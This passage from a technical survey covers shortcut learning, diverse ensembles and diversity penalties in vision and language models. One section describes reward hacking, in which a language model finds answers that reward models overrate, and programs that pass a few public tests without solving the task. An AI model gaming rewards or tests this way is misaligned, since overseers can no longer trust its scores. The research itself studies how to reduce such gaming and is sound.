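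Bhalla and colleagues then trained a linear probe on these concept weights for Waterbirds. It classified 98% of landbirds on land correctly but only 48% of waterbirds on land, because some concepts were associated with landbirds only in the training set. The average weight of "bamboo", for example, was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds in the training set, but nearly equal for the two in the test set. When they removed "bamboo", "hiking", "rainforest", "forest" and every phrase containing "forest", accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 60%, and accuracy on landbirds on land dropped by one point.

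The features clearly encode the background in a form that a linear head can exploit, but the experiment doesn't show that they lack information about the bird. Deleting a handful of words, without changing the backbone, recovered 12 points, so the probe must have had some information about the bird. The remaining errors could come from background words that were not on the list or from a weak encoding of the bird. The probe also used short lists of concepts, which may omit details that CLIP's full feature vector retains.

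BEE, the method from *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* that compares a head's weights with word vectors, follows those weights during training. They start as the word vectors of the class names, and BEE checks which unrelated concepts they move towards. For a class $k$ with weights $w_k$ and a concept with word vector $c$, the score is

$$w_k\cdot c-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot c,$$

which is high when the concept favours that class much more than it favours some other class. A language model and a dictionary of word relations first remove any concept that belongs to a class by definition. No counterexample is needed, so the method can find a shortcut that the validation images don't expose.

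For a CLIP model adapted to ImageNet, one such concept was "firemen", for the class "fire truck". The researchers used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The model recognised the peafowl in every picture without firemen, but with them it answered "peafowl" for 5.3% of the pictures and "fire truck" for 93.4%. Similarly, a man reading a newspaper reduced recognition of a Mexican hairless dog on his lap from 47.5% to 0.9%, and the model often answered "crossword" instead.

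The peafowl result counts against the claim that features are missing, because a model that recognises every peafowl shown alone already has a good feature for peafowl. The shortcut arose when the head learned from ImageNet to associate firemen with fire trucks. BEE's shortcuts persist under full fine-tuning and across backbones, so neither ordinary training of the representation nor a change of backbone reliably removes a shortcut. These results don't show whether a more diverse representation would.

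### Which shifts pretraining can repair

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers a rule of thumb for predicting when pretraining will supply the missing feature. Pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data, but it doesn't correct a bias in that data.

They derive the rule from logistic regression on inputs that all lie in a subspace $W_{\text{ref}}$. Gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

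$$\hat w=w^*_{\text{ref}}+\operatorname{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^\perp}w_{\text{init}}.$$

The training data alone determine the first term. The second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the training data, which training never changes. In this model, pretraining only sets the initial weights, so it can affect predictions for inputs outside the subspace spanned by the training data but not for inputs inside it.

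This applies to shortcuts such as the one in Waterbirds. Let the input be $(s,b)$, and suppose that $s=b$ in every training image, so the data lie along $(1,1)$. Suppose also that about 12% of the labels are wrong, which keeps the best weights finite and gives $w^*_{\text{ref}}=(1,1)$. A gull in a forest is the input $(1,-1)$.

| Initial weights | Final weights | Score for a gull in a forest |
|---|---|---|
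| $(0,0)$ | $(1,1)$ | 0 |
| $(2,0)$, shape only | $(2,0)$ | 2 |
| $(0,2)$, background only | $(0,2)$ | −2 |

All three models make identical predictions on the training images, and only their starting weights determine how they classify the gull. If we add a few images in which bird and background disagree, the data span the whole plane, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them and training reaches the same weights from any start. In this simple model, pretraining therefore affects the final weights only when there are no such exceptions, and even then it helps only if it happens to favour the bird.

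Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the rule using a measure called effective robustness. Models trained from scratch tend to fall on a line when their accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line, so it excludes gains that accompany better ordinary accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers on several modified versions of ImageNet. The models had almost no effective robustness when a tint was correlated with the label in training but not in testing. They had a good deal of it when the test images had a tint that never occurred in training.

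Results on unmodified datasets were similar. Fifty-five pretrained models all stayed within 1.8 points of the line on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original. The largest had a billion weights and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of the same models scored well above the line on sketches of ImageNet classes.

This is compatible with the 90.1% worst-group accuracy that Mehta and colleagues reached on Waterbirds by changing the backbone, because the two studies measured different things. Mehta and colleagues trained only the heads and reported raw accuracy, which includes the gain from generally better features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned whole networks and subtracted that gain. They also discuss an argument, made earlier for language models, that a pretrained model generalises better from the few exceptions it sees. A pretrained backbone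 might therefore help indirectly with a biased dataset, by learning more from 56 waterbirds on land than a network trained from scratch would.

If pretraining and correcting bias address different failures, combining them should bring both benefits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, where a model has to handle images from later years and from regions that are rare in the training set. Pretraining and refitting the head on balanced data each helped, and they corrected errors on largely different images. Using both corrected most of the errors that either one corrected alone.

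In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the biased data with pictures of women from CelebA. They changed the hair in each one from blond to another colour or the reverse, so that hair colour was the only systematic difference between the classes. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 such images gave a more robust classifier than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, and the classifier also worked for men. A network trained from scratch on edited images needed many more of them to reach comparable accuracy. The backbone evidently had the features for hair colour, and a small set of unbiased images was enough to make the classifier use them.

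### Joining separately trained networks

A stronger argument for diversifying the representation comes from work that has little to do with shortcuts. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) claim that a single training run discards features that would be useful later. Training favours a feature only if it reduces the loss beyond what the existing features achieve. If a feature only duplicates their information on the training data, regularisation tends to remove it, even though it might add information on different data.

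They define the information in a set of features $\Phi$ by the lowest loss $C_P^*(\Phi)$ that a linear head can reach on data from a distribution $P$. Joining two sets can never make the best head worse:

$$C_P^*(\Phi_1\cup\Phi_2)\le C_P^*(\Phi_2).$$

If both feature sets come from perfectly optimised networks with no limit on size, combining them also brings no improvement on the training distribution $P$. But it may still bring an improvement on another distribution $Q$, so a second network that looks redundant in training can be useful after a distribution shift.

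To test this, Zhang and Bottou trained the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times with different seeds, concatenated the feature vectors and fitted one linear head to the result. They compared the combined model with single networks of similar or greater size. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for ImageNet and for iNaturalist 2018, which contains photographs of plant and animal species.

| Backbone | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
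|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 |
| One ResNet-50, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.6 | 37.3 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 |

On iNaturalist, four separate networks beat a single wide one of the same size by nine points, though on ImageNet the difference was half a point. Making one network sixteen times larger gained less than a point on iNaturalist. The fourth and fifth rows have the same architecture and differ only in how they were trained. When the four parts trained together, the model relied almost entirely on one of them, and their individual accuracies on ImageNet differed by up to 73 points.

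Two smaller experiments support the explanation. Features from a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 reached 49.7% accuracy on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Adding weight decay, a standard regulariser, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered it on CIFAR-100 to 29.2%. Zhang and Bottou also joined five snapshots of one network, saved during a single run with large steps. On tasks with only a few examples per class, this worked about as well as joining five separate networks, so the network had learned useful features during training and then lost them.

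Fine-tuning the joined network as a whole brings the problem back, because it is again a single training run. Zhang and Bottou get good results by fine-tuning each member separately, freezing them all, and then fitting a common head.

None of these networks had a diversity penalty, which makes the result more striking as evidence that one backbone is incomplete. The result is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because ImageNet offers many features that are about equally hard to learn, so different seeds learn different ones. Every seed learned colour on the drawings used by Scimeca and colleagues, so joining ten of those networks would have produced ten colour detectors.

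The tumour images of Camelyon17 are closer to the problem of shortcuts. Zhang and Bottou compared representations there by their accuracy at a hospital not used in training. With settings tuned only on the training hospitals, a single network reached 66.6%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs. Twenty joined networks reached 76.5%, with a standard deviation of half a point. An earlier method called Bonsai, which trains networks on adversarially reweighted data so that they find different features and then distils them into one, reached 78.2% with only two rounds of training. Bonsai's lead over the twenty joined networks is smaller than its own variation between runs. Even so, two networks trained to be different matched twenty that differed only by seed. A diversity penalty on whole networks, like Yunis's penalised ensembles, would also have to match a large ensemble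 with far fewer networks.

### Training an encoder to ignore backgrounds

The most successful change to a representation on Waterbirds removes information rather than adding it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, published in May 2026, found that CLIP's vector for a scene is nearly the sum of an object vector and a background vector, and based a training method on this.

1. The researchers cut an object out of its photograph and paste it onto many random backgrounds. They average the frozen encoder's vectors for these composites and scale the average to length 1. The object's contribution is the same in every composite and survives the averaging. The backgrounds blend into a common average that is the same for every object, so it can't help to classify anything. The leftover variance falls in proportion to the number of backgrounds, so with 100 of them it is 1% of what a single background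 contributes.
2. They unfreeze the encoder and train it to map the object to this averaged vector whatever background it appears on.

They then freeze the new encoder and train an ordinary linear head on the biased data. They also train a control encoder on the same composites for the same length of time, but with class labels and the usual classification loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent.

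| Encoder under the linear head | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP 2, 95% match | SigLIP 2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| Control | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| Background-invariant | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

The paper claims the first worst-group accuracy above 90% on Waterbirds for training data with no exceptions. A control that only exposed CLIP to random backgrounds reached 71.4%, which supports crediting the method itself. The content of the averaged vectors also matters. When the researchers replaced them with one arbitrary vector per class, the encoder still did well on synthetic images but fell to 11.7% on a real-world task.

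This claim needs qualifying because the composites use birds from the same photo collection that Sagawa and colleagues used to make Waterbirds, so the encoder trained on images very similar to the test images. Results on other data are less dramatic but still encouraging. On natural photographs of two pairs of similar birds, the method improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original encoder. The improvement was 30 points in telling cars from trucks when every car in the training data stood on grass and every truck on water, even though the composites had included no trucks.

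The method's main limitation is that, unlike a diversity penalty, it works only for a shortcut that someone has already identified and can cut away from the object. The researchers say it would not work on CelebA, where gender can't be separated from the face. Where exceptions to the shortcut exist, changing the encoder is hardly necessary. When 95% of backgrounds matched, a head refitted on balanced data reached 91.3% with the original CLIP features, less than a percentage point below the new encoder.

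### Choosing a better backbone instead

Those who trust the backbone can answer that if ResNet-50 lacks a feature, a model pretrained on more varied images may have it. Such a model is often free to download, whereas ten ImageNet networks take ten times as much compute to train and run as one.

The evidence from Waterbirds supports this answer well. Pretrained features did as well as any mixture under heavy label noise, and a head trained on balanced data can exceed 90% accuracy with CLIP's features. When an ordinary head on a modern backbone fails, as it does with CLIP and SigLIP 2 without exceptions, the problem is which of the available features the head uses. Worst-group accuracy was 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with the newer SigLIP 2, so switching backbones didn't solve this problem.

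The evidence for diversifying the representation is stronger where even a new head trained on unbiased data falls short. On their digit-and-photograph images, Addepalli and colleagues found that no new head came within 20 points of a retrained network. The iNaturalist results agree: four joined backbones beat one by nine points, even though the head learned from the target task's own labels. A larger network was no substitute for the four. This suggests that size alone doesn't add the missing features, but all the networks in that comparison had learned from ImageNet, so it didn't test how much a broader collection of images would add.

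Zhang and Bottou's experiments with much larger models suggest a compromise that needs less compute. They took four networks of different sizes that Meta's researchers had pretrained on a billion Instagram images, fine-tuned each one separately on ImageNet and joined their features. Together the four have 2.3 billion weights and reached 85.5% accuracy, against 85.8% for a single network from the same family with 10 billion. The test involved no shift away from the fine-tuning data, so it didn't directly measure reliance on shortcuts. It does show that existing backbones can be combined into a richer representation without pretraining anything new.

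## Whether models that share a backbone make different predictions

Four joined backbones hold more features than one but take about four times as much computation per image. Ensembles built on large models therefore usually share a single backbone, and each member adds only a head or a small set of weights. A diversity penalty can make these additions very different, but the members may still converge to nearly the same predictions, which researchers call collapse.

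### Different weights, same predictions

Heads trained on the same frozen features have the same inputs, labels and loss. If the heads are linear, the usual classification losses are convex in the weights, so different seeds cannot end up in separate local minima. Training moves every head towards the same classifier, and the seed mainly affects the part of the weights that does not change the outputs on the training images.

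A penalty on the weights can push the heads apart without making their predictions differ. For example, the perpendicular heads $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ make identical predictions if both features encode the background as +1 for water and −1 for land.

These two heads have high weight-space diversity, which is the difference between members' parameters, and no function-space diversity, which is the difference between their predictions. For linear heads a short formula connects the two. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features over real images, the outputs of two heads have the covariance

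$$\operatorname{cov}(w_1\cdot h,\;w_2\cdot h)=w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2.$$

A penalty on the weights uses $w_1^\top w_2$ instead. Perpendicular weights guarantee uncorrelated outputs only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity, which whitening produces. In the example, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1, so the outputs have a correlation of 1 even though the weights have a dot product of 0.

### Penalising weights or activations

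*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, from July 2026, compares a penalty on weights with a penalty on activations. In the basic set-up, 32 linear heads start from different random weights and learn the same classes from the same frozen features. The weight penalty is the average squared cosine between the heads,

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(w_i,w_j),$$

where $K$ is the number of heads and $w_i$ lists all the weights of head $i$. The researchers measured weight-space diversity as 1 minus the average absolute cosine. On a small convolutional network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, the penalty raised it from 0.037 to 0.981. Without the penalty the heads were nearly parallel, and with it they were nearly perpendicular.

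The covariance penalty works on what the heads compute. Each head gets a small hidden layer, and the penalty compares the activations of all these layers over a batch of $N$ images. If $Z$ holds the centred activations, with one row per image and $D$ columns per head, the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{cov}}=\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert\frac1N Z^\top Z-I\right\rVert_F^2.$$

The penalty pushes the correlations between different activations towards 0 and the variance of each activation towards 1, so a head can't minimize the penalty by shrinking its activations. Two heads that read copies of the same feature would have strongly correlated activations, which would increase the penalty.

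The table compares sets of ten members on familiar images, which are new images of the classes in the training set. Prediction variance is the variance of the predicted probabilities across members. Its square root is the typical distance between one member's probability and the average, in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also in percentage points.

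| Ten members | Prediction variance (×10⁻³) | Typical distance | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heads, weight penalty | 0.05 | 0.7 | 13.5 |
| Heads with a hidden layer, covariance penalty | 9.3 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Separate networks | 22.1 | 15 | 3.5 |

Linear heads trained with the weight penalty typically predict probabilities that differ by less than a percentage point. The covariance penalty gives much of the variety in predictions that separate networks give, while running the backbone only once. However, the variance among these predictions differed a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about half the average.

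The first two rows also differ in architecture, because only the covariance heads have a hidden layer. A control on handwritten digits removes this difference by giving all 32 heads a hidden layer. The prediction variance (×10⁻³) was 0.124 without a penalty, 0.117 with the weight penalty and 0.722 with the covariance penalty. The weight penalty had no effect there because it acted on the hidden layer, and a head's output layer can undo a rotation of its hidden layer. The covariance penalty's figure was again very unstable from run to run.

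When the researchers trained the backbone along with the heads, the members became more alike. The variance dropped from 0.124 to 0.023 without a penalty and from 0.722 to 0.058 with the covariance penalty. Every head's gradient updates the same backbone, which presumably learns features that suit all the heads.

No penalty of this kind can remove all correlation between accurate heads, because activations that both encode the correct class are correlated through the class itself. A strong enough penalty must therefore damage the classifier. Ross and colleagues compared gradients instead of predictions on the training data for the same reason. In the July 2026 experiments, results were best at a penalty strength of 0.5 and much worse at 4.

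### Detecting unfamiliar images

The covariance penalty is intended for recognising unfamiliar inputs. If the members disagree about an image, the system flags it as unlike the training data. The next table gives the AUC of this test. "Near" inputs come from related classes or topics that were not in the training set. "Far" inputs are quite different, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

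| Frozen backbone | Near, weight penalty | Near, covariance penalty | Far, weight penalty | Far, covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 10 heads | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.679 | 0.605 |
| ResNet-18, 32 heads | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.892 | 0.912 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 32 heads | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| DistilBERT, 32 heads | 0.773 | 0.752 | 0.881 | 0.886 |

On the small network in the first row, the covariance penalty made the predictions about 170 times as varied, and the additional disagreement made detection worse. On the two stronger image networks, it improved detection, mostly for far inputs. The researchers conclude that better features are needed before diversity can improve detection.

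The benefit is modest even there. On the same ResNet-18, the simplest detector flags an image when an ordinary classifier's highest probability is low. It scores 0.859 on near inputs and 0.909 on far ones, practically the same as 32 heads with the covariance penalty. Searching for the most similar training images in feature space does better than either, scoring 0.887 and 0.934.

The researchers froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and used it to sort newsgroup posts into five topics. Their near inputs were posts on five other topics, and their far inputs were posts with the words shuffled. The weight penalty raised weight-space diversity from 0.212 to 0.909 and detection of far inputs from 0.825 to 0.881, without reducing accuracy. The covariance penalty did not significantly improve detection of far inputs and was significantly worse on near ones, so its advantage on images didn't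 carry over to the one language model in the study.

None of these scores measures whether a head avoids a shortcut. An image of a gull in a forest contains nothing unfamiliar, since the training set has many gulls and many forests. To avoid the shortcut, at least one head must classify the gull as a waterbird. Thirty-two heads could disagree strongly about house numbers and still all classify birds by the background.

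Conversely, a set of heads can include the one that Teney and colleagues are looking for and still score low on diversity for an image. Suppose that 31 heads assign probability 1 to the gull being a landbird and one assigns probability 1 to it being a waterbird. The variance of the predicted probability is then $\frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{31}{32}\approx0.03$, compared with 0.25 if the heads were evenly split.

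### Rewarding disagreement on blurred images

A penalty can compare the members' predictions directly if it uses images on which those predictions can differ. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, from August 2026, uses blurred copies of the training images for this. Its spiking networks, whose units exchange discrete pulses, classify satellite images by type of land. Each frozen backbone has five heads.

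In every batch, the researchers blur each image with a probability of 30%. The heads learn the correct labels from the sharp images. The blurred ones have no labels, and training rewards the heads for disagreeing on them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-0.3\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{JS}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{JS}}$ is the average divergence of each head's predicted probabilities from the mean of all five, and it is zero when all the heads predict the same probabilities.

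Blur was chosen based on a test of five separately trained networks. A standard measure of their disagreement rose from 0.023 on sharp images to 0.288 on heavily blurred ones, a larger increase than most other distortions produced. The heads are therefore trained to disagree on blurred images, where independently trained networks also disagree.

The researchers tested sets of three backbones with five heads each on images from another collection of satellite and aerial images. The disagreement term raised the AUC for detecting these images from 95.1% to 97.1% with transformer backbones and from 91.3% to 92.1% with ResNets. Accuracy on familiar images changed by no more than a tenth of a point. Five complete networks without the term scored slightly lower than the three backbones with diverse heads, at 94.8% and 91.8%, and required more compute.

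Even with the disagreement term, using more backbones raised the score. One transformer backbone with five heads scored 94.8%, two scored 96.5% and three scored 97.1%. Part of the gain from the term may also have little to do with diversity itself, because the detector flags images whose average prediction is uncertain, and heads that disagree about degraded images make that average uncertain.

Blurred images would probably be a poor choice for Waterbirds. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps large areas of colour, so a waterbird would still be surrounded by blue and a landbird by green. The heads could disagree about these images without any head learning to separate the bird from the background.

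### Adapters and normalisation scales

Members with their own LoRA adapters can change the features, which heads on frozen features cannot do, and each member doesn't need to store a full copy of the model. Member $m$ uses the weights $W+B_mA_m$ in every adapted layer, where $W$ is shared and only $A_m$ and $B_m$ are specific to that member.

Such members start out making identical predictions. Common practice is to fill $A_m$ with random numbers and $B_m$ with zeros, so the product is zero and every member reproduces the pretrained model exactly. The random numbers affect a member's predictions only once $B_m$ is no longer zero. All members train on the same loss, which has no term that rewards differences between them.

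Sharing the backbone in this way saves memory but not much computation. The members' features differ from the first adapted layer onwards, so each member needs its own pass through the network. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) reports that, with a standard vision transformer, four LoRA members store 88.5 million weights, while four separate networks store 343.5 million. Both need about 68 billion multiplications per image, four times as many as a single network.

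Şuteu and Şerban's method gives each member even fewer weights of its own. A normalisation layer rescales every feature to a standard range and then multiplies it by a learned scale. Each member has its own scales, limited to values between 0 and 1, and its own head, and the members share all other weights. A member with a scale of 0.9 on one feature and 0.1 on another relies heavily on the first and largely ignores the second.

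The diversity term acts on these scales. For each feature, it takes the scales $s_1,\dots,s_M$ of the $M$ members, turns them into shares that add up to 1 and sums the logarithms of the shares:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Training minimises this sum, which favours unequal shares. The sum is −1.39 when two members both have a scale of 0.5. If the scales are 0.9 and 0.1, it is −8.0 at a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, but only −1.54 at $\tau = 1$. A low temperature therefore pushes each feature towards use by a single member, while a high one allows several members to use it.

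This penalty acts on parameters, so it could in principle have the same problem as perpendicular heads. Şuteu and Şerban checked by varying the temperature and comparing the similarity of the members' scales with the benefit from averaging their predictions. They measured that benefit as the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction, a difference that is zero when the members all agree. The correlation between similarity and benefit had a magnitude of about 0.85 on a wide ResNet and at least 0.83 on two other convolutional networks.

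So weight-space diversity is a good guide to function-space diversity here, although it was a poor one for the linear heads. A likely reason is that the members share the layers after each scale, so a member can't use a later layer of its own to cancel the change. Two members with different weights could still make the same predictions if the features are redundant, since each could use a different copy of the same information.

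### How much the members of a fine-tuned ensemble differ

Şuteu and Şerban then fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers, with four members in each kind of ensemble. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results in per cent. The last column is the AUC for detecting far inputs.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Far detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.8 | 4.2 | 80.3 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies | 93.1 | 2.9 | 81.6 |
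| LoRA adapters | 92.1 | 7.9 | 85.7 |
| Normalisation scales with diversity term | 93.1 | 1.5 | 80.3 |

The members with different scales are well calibrated but detect unfamiliar images no better than a single network. Şuteu and Şerban attribute this to the features the members share. The members can weigh these features differently for images that the backbone represents well, including moderately corrupted ones. To disagree about an image unlike anything the backbone encodes, they would need different features, but theirs differ only in scale. On ImageNet, too, the method had the lowest calibration error of the four but detected far inputs less well than separate copies or LoRA adapters did.

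The LoRA ensemble was the best at detection on both datasets, although it had no diversity term. Şuteu and Şerban attribute this to its adapters, which moved the members further from the pretrained model than the other methods did. The separate copies also all started from one pretrained network, and they detected far inputs less well than the LoRA members despite training many more weights. How far the members move apart evidently matters more than how many weights they can train.

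The pattern is different on text. For the language model BERT on a dataset of film reviews, the detection score was 70.2% for a single network, 70.8% for LoRA adapters, 74.8% for separate copies and 75.4% for normalisation scales with the diversity term. The best score in that comparison, 77.6%, came from the method in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025), which removes a different set of a transformer's attention heads for each member and merges what remains into one network. (Attention heads are components inside the transformer, not classifier heads.) Each member then combines the words of a text somewhat differently, so the variety comes from the architecture and needs no penalty.

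Şuteu and Şerban believe theirs is the first ensemble with a shared backbone to control diversity during training. However, a penalty on LoRA adapters for reward models, described below, appears to have done so in 2024.

### Diversity from learning rates

Members can also come to make different predictions without a diversity term, if training allows it. In *POETS*, Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) train an ensemble of 16 language models that share everything except a LoRA adapter on the final layer, which turns features into words. They train the shared part as well. The models learn by reinforcement, writing answers, receiving a score for each and becoming more likely to write those that scored well.

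Several choices keep the members apart:

- The adapters learn 10 to 100 times as fast as the shared part. They can therefore move apart before the shared part has adapted to the task.
- Each member sees the data differently. For every answer, it draws a random whole number with an average of 1 and counts the answer that many times. About 37% of answers get a zero and are ignored by that member.
- The adapters have a rank of 128, much higher than is usual for LoRA. Menet and colleagues tried ranks from 16 to 256 and found that higher ranks consistently gave more diversity.

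Menet and colleagues measured diversity by how little the members' probabilities for complete answers overlap, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the best runs, diversity rose from 0 to about 1 within the first 5% of training, then declined slowly as the members converged on good answers. When they switched off the random counting, the members stayed much more alike. Sixteen members took only 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one.

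A high value on this scale is weak evidence that the members rely on different features. Two language models can write the same program with different variable names, and their outputs then don't overlap at all. With a two-class classifier, by contrast, a different prediction is at least a different answer.

One of the experiments comes close to testing for a shortcut. The models wrote programs for coding contests and received credit for passing public tests. Each problem had only 2.65 public tests on average, and a program can pass that few without solving the problem. Menet and colleagues then tested the programs on a much larger set of private tests. The ensemble improved on both sets, while a single model with the same fast-learning final layer improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones.

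The ensemble also did better after a shift in a packing problem, where the models wrote rules for fitting items into as few bins as possible. On the training setting, the ensemble's rules needed 1.02% more bins than the ideal and a single model's needed 1.05% more. On a new setting, the ensemble's rules needed 0.71% more and the single model's 1.01% more. Both experiments compare an ensemble with a single model, so they don't separate the benefit of diversity from the benefit of having 16 members.

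### Reward models

Collapse affects language models most directly when it occurs in reward models. A reward model predicts how much people would like an answer to a given prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then train a language model to produce answers that it scores highly. The language model tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should get a low score from the others.

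Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models' mistakes depend on a shared starting point. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5, differing only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human judgements. This gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights.

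On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. To see where the models differed, Eisenstein and colleagues let one reward model pick the best of several answers and had the others score its choice. Models that shared its pretraining rated the choice much more highly than models with a different pretraining seed did. This gap remained in the larger models. When choosing the best of 16 answers for summaries and assistant conversations, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time.

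Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of these reward models, so the models shared no frozen weights. Starting from the same pretrained network was still enough to give them many of the same errors. Five reward models with different pretraining seeds also worked better as an ensemble than five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, though both ensembles improved on a single model.

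Most people can't pretrain a language model five times, so a penalty that produced the same variety from one pretrained model would be useful. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this with LoRA adapters in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They found that adapters with different random initializations gave poor estimates of uncertainty, and suspected that the adapters were too similar.

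Their penalty stacks the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_N$ of all members into one tall matrix $A$. If the members are identical, the stack has the same rank as a single $A_m$. If their rows are all independent, the rank is $N$ times as high. Gradient training can't increase a rank directly, so Zhai and colleagues maximise a smooth substitute, the sum of the singular values divided by the overall size of the matrix:

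$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}.$$

For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are $(1,0)$ and $\sqrt2$ if the rows are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Zhai and colleagues then train the language model, reducing the reward for each answer in proportion to the standard deviation of the members' scores. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion weights, they report that the ensemble estimates uncertainty well and that the reduced reward limits reward hacking.

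The ratio measures diversity only in the weights, and only for half of each adapter. If $B_m$ is zero, a member behaves exactly like the pretrained model, whatever $A_m$ contains. Members' rows can also be perpendicular and still pick up redundant features, as with the perpendicular heads described earlier.

The spread of scores across reward models can also be misleading. The training data compare two answers to the same prompt, so only the difference between their scores matters. One reward model could score every answer to a given prompt five points higher than another does and still rank them identically. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two answers' scores, which keeps the scores centred on zero. The loss that Zhai and colleagues give has no such term, so some of the disagreement they measure may come from shifts that don't affect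 the rankings.

More variety among reward models doesn't help when the data lead them all to the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases, even with different pretraining seeds. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. The whole ensemble gave these outputs high scores. Length was evidently an easy cue that every reward model learned, as colour was for every seed trained on the drawings used by Scimeca and colleagues.

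A diversity penalty is meant for this situation, but none of these studies tests the input-gradient form on a language model. Zhai and colleagues penalise the adapters' matrices, Menet and colleagues use no penalty, and Eisenstein and colleagues vary only the seeds. LoRA reward models would suit an input-gradient penalty in some respects, because they normally share one frozen table of word embeddings, which makes their gradients comparable, and each has a single output to differentiate.

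A shared reliance on length would still be hard to detect from input gradients. For text, these gradients measure only the effect of small changes to the embeddings of words already in the answer, not the effect of adding a sentence. Two reward models could therefore have perpendicular gradients on every training answer and still both prefer longer answers.

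## What data it takes to choose the right head

Suppose diversity training works, and one of 64 heads classifies birds by their shape. Someone still has to find that head, and they can't do so from the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) explains why using a near-optimal set, which contains every function whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Any two functions in this set make nearly the same predictions on that distribution, so held-out images from the same source can't separate them either.

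In a version of Waterbirds where the background always matches the bird type, one labelled picture of a gull in a forest would do more to distinguish a head that uses shape from one that uses background than any number of images from the training distribution.

The information needed to choose the right head has to come from outside the training set. Deep feature reweighting uses hundreds of labelled images, balanced across birds and backgrounds, to fit a new head. Choosing from an existing set of diverse heads should take fewer labels, because they are used only to score the heads. Researchers can also train heads to disagree on unlabelled images from the new setting, but they then need a few labels or some human judgement to pick one.

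### How many labels selection takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. If a head has true accuracy $a$ in the new setting and scores $\hat a$ on $n$ labelled images from it, then

$$P(|\hat a-a|>\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $K$ heads, the probability that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $K$ times as large. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

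$$n=\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating every head's accuracy to within 5 points ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) with 95% probability ($\delta = 0.05$) takes $\ln(80)/0.005$, or 877, labels for two heads and 1,570 for 64 heads. The number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of heads, but it quadruples when $\varepsilon$ is halved.

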